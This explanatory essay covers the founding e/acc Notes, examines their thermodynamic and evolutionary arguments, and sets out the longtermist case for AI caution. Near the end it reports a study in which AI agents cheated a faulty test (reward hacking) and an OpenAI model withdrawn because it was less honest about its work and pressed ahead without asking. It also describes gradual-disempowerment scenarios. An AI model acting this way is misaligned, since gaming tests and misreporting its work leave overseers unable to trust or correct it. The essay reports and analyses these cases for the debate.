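# The founding e/acc tenets of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord and the longtermist case for AI caution

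## The 2022 post, its authors and the caution they opposed

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement that wants technological and economic growth to go faster, above all in artificial intelligence. It took shape on Twitter in 2022. That summer, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and Bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the closest thing the movement has to a founding text. They argued from thermodynamics and evolution that people should help technology, markets and AI along instead of holding them back. The people they opposed feared that advanced AI could end human civilisation, and wanted the world to approach it slowly or at least carefully. Many of them belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

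The Notes appeared in Jezos's Substack newsletter on 10 July 2022. They are a list of points that takes a few minutes to read. In the opening lines, the authors call them "quickly put together" and say they grew out of public and private conversations. Many steps of the argument get one sentence each. The authors refer to their opponents only by labels such as "AGI alarmists" and "anti-AGI factions of EA", and don't name or quote anyone who holds the views they reject.

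The name was about two months older. A writer using the pseudonym Swarthy introduced it in a May 2022 Substack post, which Jezos and Bayeslord recommend to their readers as the original. Jezos announced the movement on Twitter the same month. As Nadia Asparouhova recounts in *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), several people replied by asking, with some swearing, what e/acc was, and Jezos has since admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", internet slang for a deliberately unserious message.

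### How the founders tell it

The two founders described the movement's beginnings at length in a conversation on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms, where the investor Marc Andreessen also spoke. In the transcript, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, dated 3 March 2023, Jezos begins by saying that physicists who think about the eventual heat death of the universe can slide into nihilism, as he had. He recovered by working out which forces had produced life and intelligence and where they were heading. He opened anonymous accounts, began spending his nights in Spaces, and met Bayeslord there.

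Bayeslord remembers five or ten people, perhaps twenty, in these rooms at three or four in the morning. Jezos says they bonded over mocking EA and AI safety, and more broadly anyone they saw as a hall monitor trying to control other people's lives. The name came out of this mockery. EA was popular, Jezos says, "and we decided to troll them a bit". He thinks a participant called Zesty coined the name.

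Jezos also describes a more earnest purpose. He says talented friends had become depressed about the future after reading too much LessWrong, the web forum where much of the AI-risk debate took place, or too much Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk writer who helped start the blog it grew from. He wanted an optimistic ideology that would spread as easily as the gloom had. His intended audience included engineers frustrated by bureaucracy at large technology companies.

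Bayeslord says the group was busy and did not want to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, so it published bare principles and trusted sympathetic readers to fill in the rest. He adds that the resulting vagueness was unintentional, but that it gave critics less to attack and helped the idea survive. This is a plausible explanation of how e/acc spread, and also a reason not to mistake the Notes for a worked-out system.

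All of this is recollection, shared in friendly company after the label had caught on, and the dates are approximate. Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, places the first late-night talks early in the Covid pandemic. Jezos later dated the pessimism he was reacting to, and his experiment with an anonymous account, to late 2021 and early 2022. The hostility to EA is evident from the name, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

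### The physicist behind Beff Jezos

Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist whom Forbes identified in December 2023. Later that month he described his career in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He trained as a theoretical physicist, took a doctorate in quantum machine learning, and worked on quantum computing at Google, where he helped build TensorFlow Quantum, a tool for combining machine learning with quantum programs. He says that after years of studying the very large and the very small, he came to think that the physics that matters most for life lies in between, in the thermodynamics of systems that stay out of equilibrium by taking in energy. He then left Google, sold his car, moved back in with his parents and bought about $100,000 worth of graphics processors.

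His company, Extropic, designs computers that use thermodynamic fluctuations for AI, whereas quantum computers have to suppress such noise. It had raised $14.1 million by the time of the interview. Verdon says he wrote the Notes with Bayeslord around the time he founded the company, which partly explains why a manifesto about markets and regulation opens with free energy and entropy. As the founder of an AI hardware firm, he also had a stake in arguing against restraints on AI, though this has no bearing on whether the physics is right. Bayeslord is a different person, according to Verdon, and remains anonymous.

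Jezos and Bayeslord also acknowledge the philosopher Nick Land, crediting him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Land developed his accelerationism with others at Warwick University in the 1990s. Evans (2025) describes it as a nihilist version of Californian transhumanism that called for speeding up "techno-capital", meaning technology and markets as a single self-reinforcing process, beyond the human. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, Land warns readers that one of accelerationism's predictions is that they will be too slow to deal with it coherently. In the Spaces conversation Andreessen, who said that he was no expert on Land, summed up Land's view as a machine with its own goals that nobody can stop and that has enslaved mankind. Another speaker, Amjad Masad of the software company Replit, said that it might not run for humanity's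 benefit at all. Jezos and Bayeslord keep Land's idea of techno-capital but are optimistic about it. They argue that it rewards those who contribute to it, that civilisation grows, and that people should choose to help. They are still closer to Land than their optimism suggests, because the Notes also disclaim any particular allegiance to biological life. Land later took up the anti-democratic politics of the blogger Curtis Yarvin, but the footnote borrows only his point about capitalism.

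### What caution about AI meant in mid-2022

EA began with the questions of which charities save the most lives for a given sum and how much a well-off person should donate. Jezos rejected even charitable giving. A post from his account, quoted in Mother Jones, calls donations to charity a waste because a charity does not sustain itself and grow as a company does, and recommends investing in start-ups instead.

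By 2022 a large part of EA had turned to the distant future. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live then. If humanity lasts for even a fraction of the time that Earth stays habitable, nearly everyone who will ever live is yet to be born. Longtermists therefore worry most about existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the future's potential. A permanent global tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died in setting it up, while a disaster that killed half of humanity would not if the survivors could recover.

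Many longtermists ranked AI at or near the top of these risks. They were concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. (Verdon dislikes the term because he thinks it treats the human mind as the standard for all minds.) Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers or humanity intend, and these longtermists feared that someone would build AGI before anyone had learned to align it.

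Caution covered a range of positions. At one end was technical research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the dangers of AI in 2005, and the blog that preceded LessWrong followed a year later. Asparouhova calls AI safety in those decades a "cottage research field" that rich technologists supported much as a financier might support the arts. Further along were people who wanted particular lines of work to go more slowly, or who feared that competing developers would cut corners to finish first. At the far end were people who wanted to hold back AGI research itself.

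That last position had little public presence when the Notes appeared in July 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months came in March 2023. Jezos and Bayeslord were attacking a body of ideas, and what they thought it might lead to, more than any law in force or close to passing.

Most effective altruists and AI-safety writers also favored technology, and many worked in the industry. They expected medicine, energy, computing and eventually AI itself to make the future far better, but thought that a few technologies, AGI above all, needed different handling. The phrase "anti-AGI factions of EA" partly reflects this, since it refers to only part of the movement and a single technology. Press coverage in late 2023 mostly dropped that distinction. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’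 and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* noted that the coverage set effective altruists who wanted to slow progress toward AGI against accelerationists who wanted full speed.

### The panopticon paper

Bayeslord explains his motives more specifically than Jezos does. He says that in January 2022 the two of them were discussing a paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that had unsettled Bayeslord when it came out in 2019. In what he admits is a loose paraphrase, he tells the audience that Bostrom's recommendation for keeping civilisation stable is "to impose a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government". "I just don't want to live in a panopticon," he says. Covid had made that sort of control seem more realistic to him. At the same time Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and then one of EA's most prominent donors, was gaining political influence. Bayeslord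 saw a philosophy of total control converging with a group of people who had ever more money to act on it.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back once drawn. His main illustration is an alternative history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Some people would evade a ban on physics research, a ban on glass would fail, and a tiny fraction of people would destroy cities out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. In reality, nuclear bombs need kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and Bostrom attributes this to luck.

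Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his term for the present state of the world, in which governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

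He then considers possible remedies. He rejects halting technology altogether because it is hardly realistic and success would mean permanent stagnation, itself an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, but it cannot help where no protection exists. Changing human motives would have to work on almost everyone. The remaining options are far stronger policing and global governance. He sketches a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, software watches the feeds, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output.

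Bayeslord treats this conditional claim as a plan. Bostrom says that surveillance and world government would be needed to stabilise civilisation in a range of scenarios, and that this counts as one reason in their favour. He also says that surveillance could shield despots and crush unpopular opinions, that a captured world government might end political progress for good, and that he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". The tags address the danger of mass destruction becoming easy for individuals, but do little about an arms race between states. His practical suggestions are far milder, such as tracking materials in biology laboratories and running background checks on their staff. AI plays a small part in the paper, which mentions a race to build superintelligent machines in a footnote.

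Still, Bayeslord's fear had some basis in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom argues that a surveillance system might have to exist before the danger appears, because there might be only hours or days of warning. He adds that some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection. A reader who rejects any such trade is disagreeing with something Bostrom does argue. But the paper does not show that effective altruists were about to carry out a plan for such surveillance. It gives even less support to Verdon's later claim, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, that AI safety proponents in general "have proposed having a global panopticon".

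The political half of the worry became outdated sooner. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, four months after the Notes appeared, and by the time of the Spaces conversation Bayeslord was citing him as proof that his opponents' ideology was imploding. As Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observes, many people outside Silicon Valley first heard of EA through Bankman-Fried's rise and fall, so the movement that Jezos and Bayeslord had set out to tease was soon far better known and much less respected. The Notes mention neither Bankman-Fried nor Bostrom. They do mention a panopticon once, of the kind Jezos and Bayeslord associate with the Chinese Communist Party, to argue that even a government able to see everything could not steer a system as complex as a civilisation.

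## What the Notes argue, and whether the physics and biology support it

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* begins with a claim about matter and ends with one about what people should do. This section sets out the argument connecting them, then tests it.

### The argument in order

Jezos and Bayeslord write that life arose through dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis of the physicist Jeremy England. When an outside source such as sunlight pushes energy through a collection of particles, the particles keep rearranging. Some arrangements are better than others at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat, and over time matter can drift into the better ones. Jezos and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into more entropy (roughly, the degree to which energy and matter have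 spread out). Replication helps do this because two organisms burn more fuel than one, and they treat evolution as a special case of the principle. They see intelligence as the same adaptation on a shorter timescale, since a clever animal can adjust in an afternoon to a new food source that a species may need thousands of generations to adapt to.

Jezos and Bayeslord describe groups of agents, such as firms and states, as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Under capitalism, they argue, resources tend to go to the groups that are useful to civilisation as a whole. For example, a company that finds a cheaper way to make steel attracts money and staff, and its rivals copy it or shrink. This happens without anyone surveying the whole economy, so they call capitalism a form of intelligence.

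They then argue that central control cannot match it. Regulators rely on simple models of a chaotic system, see only part of it, and receive information that degrades on its way up the hierarchy. Even total surveillance would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to concepts a human can understand. Corruption at the top spreads to everything below. Control also tends to suppress the variety a civilisation needs to adapt, so a controlled system may do well for a while but will eventually fall behind an adaptive one. In a footnote they extend this argument to government, imagining an archipelago of "network states" that compete for members and capital.

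The Notes conclude from this that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow larger, smarter and better at finding energy. They also argue that intelligence will eventually have to leave biological bodies behind, because most free energy lies beyond Earth.

The argument is appealing because it applies one principle to bacteria, companies and AI, but it works only if a strong form of its opening claim about physics is true.

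### Crooks's theorem

Jezos and Bayeslord credit that claim to the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has this name. In 1997 Chris Jarzynski derived an equality that links the work done on a system, over many repetitions of a process, to a difference in free energy. Gavin Crooks's 1999 theorem compares a process with its reverse, and implies Jarzynski's equality. The fluctuation-dissipation theorem is older, and connects how systems near equilibrium respond to a small push with how they fluctuate when left alone. Citation Needed dismisses the reference as name-dropping aimed at technologists. The label is muddled, but Jarzynski's and Crooks's results are sound, and England did build on Crooks's work.

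Suppose a system follows some path and releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T. Crooks showed that

P(path) / P(reversed path) = e^(Q/kT)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and the reversed path is the same sequence of states run backwards, with any outside forcing run backwards too. The exponent is the entropy that the path adds to the surroundings, in units of k. A process that produces 10 units is therefore e^10, or about 22,000, times likelier than its reverse. This is why nobody sees a smashed cup reassemble itself, and it is presumably where the word "exponentially" in the Notes comes from.

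But Crooks's theorem compares each path only with its own reverse. Suppose a system starts at one point and takes path A one time in a thousand, producing 10 units of entropy, and path B nine times in ten, producing 5. The probability of the return trip is then about one in 22 million for A and about six in a thousand for B. The theorem therefore allows the path that produces half as much entropy to be 900 times as likely. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, makes the same point and credits it to an anonymous referee: a path that absorbs work has an advantage over its reverse, but not necessarily over a completely different route. He calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial".

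Verdon kept the stronger reading, saying on the Lex Fridman Podcast that configurations of matter better at acquiring free energy and dissipating heat "are exponentially more likely".

### What England and his colleagues found

Working out which of two outcomes is more likely takes more information. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Kachman, Owen and England (2017) give a formula for the odds that a driven system starting in state x will end in y rather than z. The formula multiplies three ratios. The first depends on the energies of y and z, since lower-energy states are more likely. The second depends on how readily the system would return to x from each state, which is determined by the barriers between them. The third depends on the work the system absorbs from the outside drive on the way to each state. Dissipative adaptation is the proposal that,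 when energies and barriers are about equal, the system will probably end in a state it reached while absorbing a lot of work.

Even then, the work term does not always favour the outcome whose paths absorb the most work on average. The term for each outcome is an average of e^(−W/kT), where W is the work absorbed, and the paths that absorb the least work dominate that average. Suppose every path to y absorbs 5 kT of work, while half the paths to z absorb 20 kT and the other half absorb none. The paths to z absorb 10 kT on average, twice as much as those to y, yet the work term favours y by about 74 to one. This is why Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, argued for a tendency towards "exceptionally reliable" absorption of work, which is different from a tendency to absorb as much as possible.

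A system that has absorbed energy in the past also won't necessarily keep absorbing it. Kachman and colleagues simulated 20 particles that formed and broke spring-like bonds at random while an outside force shook one of them at a fixed frequency. When they made stretched bonds less likely to break, the network reorganised until it resonated with the shaking, and it absorbed far more energy than a random network. When they instead made stretched bonds more likely to break, the resonating structures broke apart, and what remained absorbed less energy than an undriven network would have. Both cases count as dissipative adaptation, but only the first matches how Jezos and Bayeslord think the universe behaves.

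England's earlier paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012, published in a journal in 2013), derives a lower bound on the heat that a self-replicator must give off. This is a minimum rather than a direction of change. The bound rises with the speed of copying and the durability of the copies, and also depends on the change in internal entropy. For the bacterium *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, England put the minimum at roughly 75 to 85 kT for each peptide bond in the cell. The measured heat was about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum. England treats this closeness to the minimum as a sign that the bacterium is well adapted, whereas Jezos and Bayeslord describe faster consumption of free energy as "more optimal".

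He illustrates the bound by comparing RNA with DNA. A self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so copying it at the same speed would have to release at least 16, more than the reaction supplies.

Physicists disagree about how much the bound establishes. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's underlying relation by a different route and judged that it rests on serious physical ideas. One consequence, as he puts it, is that a replicator that dissipates more heat has the potential to grow faster. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, denies that any such universal relationship exists. He argues that a thermodynamically consistent replicator cannot both grow and decay back into its ingredients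 at per-capita rates. If it decays into waste products instead, its decay is a separate process from its growth. Even if Ruelle is right, a replicator with the potential to grow faster will not necessarily do so.

By the time the Notes appeared, England's group was pursuing a different idea. In *Low rattling*, Chvykov, Berrueta and colleagues (2021) proposed that messy driven systems spend most of their time in configurations where the drive causes little random motion. They called this motion "rattling" and predicted that the probability of a configuration falls exponentially as its rattling increases. They tested this on small robots inside a ring. Each robot had two motorised arms that did not reach the ground, so it could move only when it and its neighbours pushed each other. When three robots repeated a fixed pattern of arm movements, more than 99 per cent of the probability was concentrated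 in 0.1 per cent of the possible states, where the robots performed orderly "dances". A different arm pattern produced largely different dances, and adding random arm movements made the order disappear.

This result doesn't show that matter seeks out energy. In a later review, *Self-organized computation in the far-from-equilibrium cell* (2022), England explains that driven systems end up in states that the drive can't easily dislodge them from, and that this can reduce dissipation. For instance, self-propelled particles packed into a crystal hardly move because their pushes cancel out. He also writes that Crooks's relation shows that no simple thermodynamic principle need govern every steady state away from equilibrium.

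The low-rattling rule cannot hold in general because, away from equilibrium, how often a system visits one state can depend on the transition rates between all the others. Calvert and Randall explain this in *A local-global principle for nonequilibrium steady states* (2023) and work out when the rule does hold. *Boltzmann-like occupation of nonequilibrium steady states on dense disordered networks* (2026) adds a broad class of networks for which the rule becomes exact as they grow, but neither paper extends it to civilisations.

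The first step of the Notes' argument treats a real but limited phenomenon as a law. Living things need free energy, and some driven matter organises itself to absorb more of it. Neither fact establishes a general bias towards futures with more dissipation, still less one towards greater and smarter civilisations. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) is sympathetic to e/acc and endorses aligning with the will of the universe, but suggests that explaining how life and consciousness emerge will take new physics.

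### Variety, competition and central control

Biology could still support the case for markets. Jezos and Bayeslord base that case on the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In their version, average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Fisher claimed only that the increase in average fitness caused by natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the part of the variation that parents reliably pass on. Mutation or a worsening environment can outweigh that increase, so a population with plenty of variance can still decline.

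Suppose two groups of equal size breed true, one growing by a factor of 1.01 each generation and the other by 1.03. Their mean fitness is 1.02. After one generation the faster group makes up slightly more than half of the total, so the mean rises by 0.000098. This increase equals the variance in fitness, 0.0001, divided by the mean, which is the theorem's form for separate generations.

The lesson Jezos and Bayeslord draw becomes less clear if the example runs for longer. After 100 generations, the faster group outnumbers the slower one by about seven to one, and the variance has fallen by more than half. Selection uses up variety, so a population needs a supply of new variants to keep improving. This supports their call for freedom to experiment. But a population containing only the faster group has no variance and grows faster than the mixture ever did. Variance is useful for finding something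 better, and its value depends on what there is to find and how much harm the failures do.

Fitness here also means only growth. If the two groups were companies, and the faster-growing one sold a product that made its customers ill, the arithmetic would be the same. The theorem also requires something like inheritance, which companies have only loosely, when imitators and spin-offs adopt their successful practices.

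The economist Friedrich Hayek made a better argument for the same preference in 1945, and it doesn't depend on Fisher. He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people who know their own trade, their own town and what they could do without. No planner can collect it, partly because much of it is never written down and goes out of date. Prices let people act on it anyway. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less of it without having to know why. The points in the Notes about partial observation and information that decays on its way up a hierarchy closely resemble this argument, and the failure of the thermodynamic argument doesn't undermine them.

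Verdon later applied this argument to companies on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said a company of 10,000 people who all reported directly to the chief executive would work badly, even if the chief executive were an AI. He said companies do better with layers, in which staff adjust their own work from hour to hour and managers check in less often but with a broader view. He compared this to error correction in quantum computers, where engineers spread information over many parts so that a fault in one doesn't destroy it.

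This is a strong argument against having a ministry decide which technologies an economy should produce, but a much weaker one against rules in general. Prices carry information about costs that somebody has to pay, and a factory that pollutes a river may pay nothing for the damage. Hayek accepted that a competitive economy could restrict poisonous substances and limit working hours. A rule can also work without anyone predicting how a chaotic system will behave, just as a fire code works without anyone predicting which building will burn. Dispersing power limits the damage from one corrupt official, but it offers less protection when any one of many actors can harm everyone, which was the problem that interested Bostrom.

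Verdon also appeals to chaos, arguing that small uncertainties grow exponentially, so nobody can forecast civilisation in detail and "the only prior we have is the laws of physics", which he thinks favour growth. If England's results don't support that reading of the laws, unpredictability supports acceleration no more than it supports regulation.

### The "will of the universe"

Even if physics did favour growth, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that facts alone don't establish what ought to be, unless some value is already among the premises. Critics on LessWrong complained that Jezos and Bayeslord never show why capturing free energy is a goal worth having. One suspected that energy use had begun as a rough proxy for things people like, and that accelerationists had then come to treat it as an end in itself.

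A commenter on the Notes illustrated the objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer, on the grounds that it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger organisms. The doctor spends the appointment explaining how nitrogen moves through the soil. The biology may be correct, but it is no reason to let her die.

Defenders can reply that resisting the trend is futile. Verdon compares thermodynamics to gravity, which people have to obey whether or not they believe in it. He says that whatever leads to maximal growth will win out, so people can join in or be left behind and "move back in the forest". But people who understand gravity can still prevent falls, for example by putting up handrails. If growth were unavoidable, there would also be little need to promote it or to worry about people who want to slow it. Verdon grants that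 the tendency is statistical and that civilisation is not on "stiff rails". His argument is then only a warning that those who hold back may lose to those who don't. That can be a good reason to pursue growth for someone who wants to survive or to win, but it doesn't show that the resulting world would be good.

He also argues that growth is fundamental to life, and that optimism is "hyperstitious", meaning that believing in a better future makes it more likely. This is probably partly true, since people seldom invest in projects they expect to fail. But it is advice on how to reach a future people already want. It is also hard to reconcile with the comparison to gravity, because if the future depends on people's beliefs, physics has not already settled it.

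Verdon comes closest to connecting the physics to the recommendation when he states what he calls the core thesis, that adaptation brought us here and "that process is good and we should keep it going". The conclusion follows if the process is good. But calling it good is a value judgement that doesn't follow from thermodynamics, and the same process also produced smallpox.

He prefers to measure civilisation by the energy it harnesses, which he considers objective and hard to game. He uses the Kardashev scale, on which a Type I civilisation commands as much power as the sunlight that reaches Earth and a Type II civilisation commands the Sun's whole output. Effective altruists, he says, count "hedons", or units of pleasure, and so might end up approving of people who only stimulate their brains' pleasure centres. Energy is easier to measure than happiness, but a town that insulates its houses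 would score lower though its residents are no worse off, and it could raise its score by running heaters outdoors. None of these replies shows that physics creates an obligation. A person who thinks that growth makes lives longer and freer has a good reason to favour it, and would have the same reason to object wherever growth made them shorter or less free.

The claim that intelligence need not stay biological also mixes facts and values. Whether machines would cope better than bodies with vacuum, radiation and very long journeys is an engineering question, and they may well do so. Having "no particular allegiance" to biological life is a preference, which Jezos and Bayeslord support with two analogies. They predict that people will one day see human-centred views of intelligence much as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. But learning that the Earth is not the centre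 of the universe gave nobody a reason to care less about its inhabitants. They also argue that humans would never have emerged if every ancestral species had feared the species that branched off from it. Humans can be glad of that outcome, but they are the descendants in that history, and Jezos and Bayeslord want them to accept the position of the ancestors.

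## Why longtermists favour caution, and how each side answers the other

The longtermist case for caution starts with a reason to settle space quickly. Bostrom (2003) pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* that stars are shining on empty space while energy that could support life is lost to entropy. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10 trillion stars, and assumed that each could support 10 billion people. Every second of delay in settling them would then mean losing more than 10 trillion potential lives.

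An accelerationist could have written all of that, but Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Suppose the future could last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1 per cent of it, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. If p is the chance of reaching that future, T its length in years, and Δ the amount by which caution raises p, then a delay of D years is worth accepting when

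(p + Δ)(T − D) > pT

If T is a billion years and caution raises p, the chance of success, from 80 to 81 per cent, caution is worth a delay of up to about 12 million years. Bostrom puts the figure at "over 10 million years" for each percentage point. Raising the chance of success by one in 100 million would more than justify a ten-year pause in AI development.

Accelerationists can use the same calculation to argue against caution, because slowing down may also risk permanent harm. Endless stagnation or a world government that nobody could remove would also be an existential catastrophe. Jezos and Bayeslord warn that trying to hold civilisation in a "static equilibrium" would end in catastrophic failure. Truthdig quotes Verdon's claim that "stagnation is far more dangerous than growth", and also quotes William MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, who worries that technological stagnation could make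 extinction more likely.

Suppose a strict licensing system for AI lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points but raised the risk of permanent tyranny by two. Δ would be zero, and the good future would be no more likely and would arrive later. A longtermist's judgment therefore depends almost entirely on these two changes in risk, which nobody knows how to measure, and hardly at all on the length of the delay. The type of caution also matters, because alignment research adds very little to the risk of tyranny, and a temporary pause probably adds less than a permanent system of surveillance.

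The 10-million-year figure also assumes that humanity will be fairly safe once it gets past the present danger. If a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe remained every year, the expected future would last only about 1,000 years, and cutting the present risk by one percentage point would be worth about ten years' delay. Accelerationists can therefore also argue that advanced AI might protect people from all other threats.

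Devin Kalish, an effective altruist who answered e/acc on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered this the most promising case for haste. In 2024, Kalish guessed that human-level AI was about 15 years away and looked for another danger as likely as AI to kill everyone in that time. Kalish judged large asteroids too rare and climate change unlikely to cause extinction within 50 years, and noted that the world had already lived with nuclear weapons for much longer than 15 years. Only engineered pathogens seemed as dangerous. Kalish still thought that rushing AI would add more risk than it removed, partly because AI would also make pathogens easier to design.

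People who give no weight to potential lives have a better reason to hurry. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which moral obligations are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would cut those lives short, and technology that could keep people alive is urgent. About 60 million people die each year out of roughly 8 billion, or 0.75 per cent. If safe AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, which is a generous assumption, a year's delay would be as bad as adding up to 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then justify a little over a year's delay, instead of 10 million years. Someone with this view could accept everything longtermists say about the danger and still reasonably favour speed, provided that delay would reduce the danger only slightly.

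### Markets, competition and alignment

Jezos and Bayeslord expect competition to direct AI towards useful ends. They want people to discover a new technology's uses through the free market, and they write of having "faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Customers would presumably abandon an AI system that harmed them, so developers would have to align their systems to sell them. A commenter on LessWrong called this position "alignment by default".

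In reply, AI-safety writers cite the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in 2012. It holds that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A machine could understand its instructions perfectly and not care about them, much as a tax lawyer can understand what a law is for while looking for a way around it. The common objection that a truly intelligent machine would understand its instructions therefore doesn't refute the thesis.

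One LessWrong commenter offered a thought experiment against the belief that every superintelligent being must be good. People put such a being in a simulation, ask it to predict what a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would do, and let its predictions control real machinery. The whole system is then highly intelligent and behaves like the paperclip-maker. This is a good argument that a highly intelligent system could behave dangerously, but it doesn't show that training or markets are likely to produce one.

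Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, explained how competition might do so in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. He imagines 1,000 fish farms on a lake, each earning $1,000 a month. The waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so together they lose all their income. A filter costs $300 a month, and if everyone runs one, they all earn $700. A farmer who switches his filter off earns $999 while the others earn $699, so the others switch theirs off too, and eventually nobody earns anything. The filters would stay on if one person owned the lake or if someone could enforce an agreement to use them.

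Competition may also fail to preserve the variety that Jezos and Bayeslord value. In July 2026 the pseudonymous AI commentator roon objected that one replicator could take nearly everything. In the example of two groups growing by 1 and 3 per cent a generation, the faster one would outnumber the slower by about 2,500 to one after 400 generations, which might not take long for software that copies itself.

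*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for markets to stop serving people, which doesn't require any AI system to rebel. In its example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply a cup of coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI can do that work more cheaply, workers lose their wages and businesses have less reason to make what people want. Governments funded by taxes on AI companies would likewise depend less on their citizens. A firm could keep humans in charge, but it might lose to competitors that handed more decisions to AI.

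Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep an income through shares or a state allowance. They expect that even then humans would have less and less say over what the economy produced, and that in a worse case AI would outbid them for land and energy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also depend on voters letting go of their influence while they still have it. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument does expose a gap in the Notes, where Jezos and Bayeslord say that markets reward whatever is useful to civilisation but never explain why civilisation would go on needing people.

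Recent evidence on how AI systems respond to rewards is mixed. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail, and forbade them to rig their code to pass it. Only 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated, but 94 per cent did so after seeing a record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Of 68 lone agents told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who were not told this.

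A customer who cannot inspect a product is in a similar position to the faulty test. But Vaid studied programming tasks without prices or customers, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Some results also favour the accelerationists. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had seen an accepted cheat, so buyers who could recognise honesty would have an honest model to choose. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

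OpenAI provided a test of commercial incentives in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks on its own, but less honest about what it had done and more inclined to press ahead without asking. Greater ability had not brought better alignment, which is what the orthogonality thesis would lead one to expect.

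Yet OpenAI held back a more capable product despite fierce commercial competition, so competition evidently doesn't make restraint impossible. Zeff calls such a withdrawal rare. A month earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI had paused some work on safety grounds days after its rival Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down. Companies seem to have some room for caution, though OpenAI's own testing caught the problem with the withdrawn product before any customer could.

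### Consciousness in successor minds

Jezos and Bayeslord care whether the minds that come after us are conscious. They want the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to spread to the stars, and suggest that intelligence becomes conscious once it is large and complex enough. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which would think and act without inner experience, because they believe, without giving evidence, that these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage.

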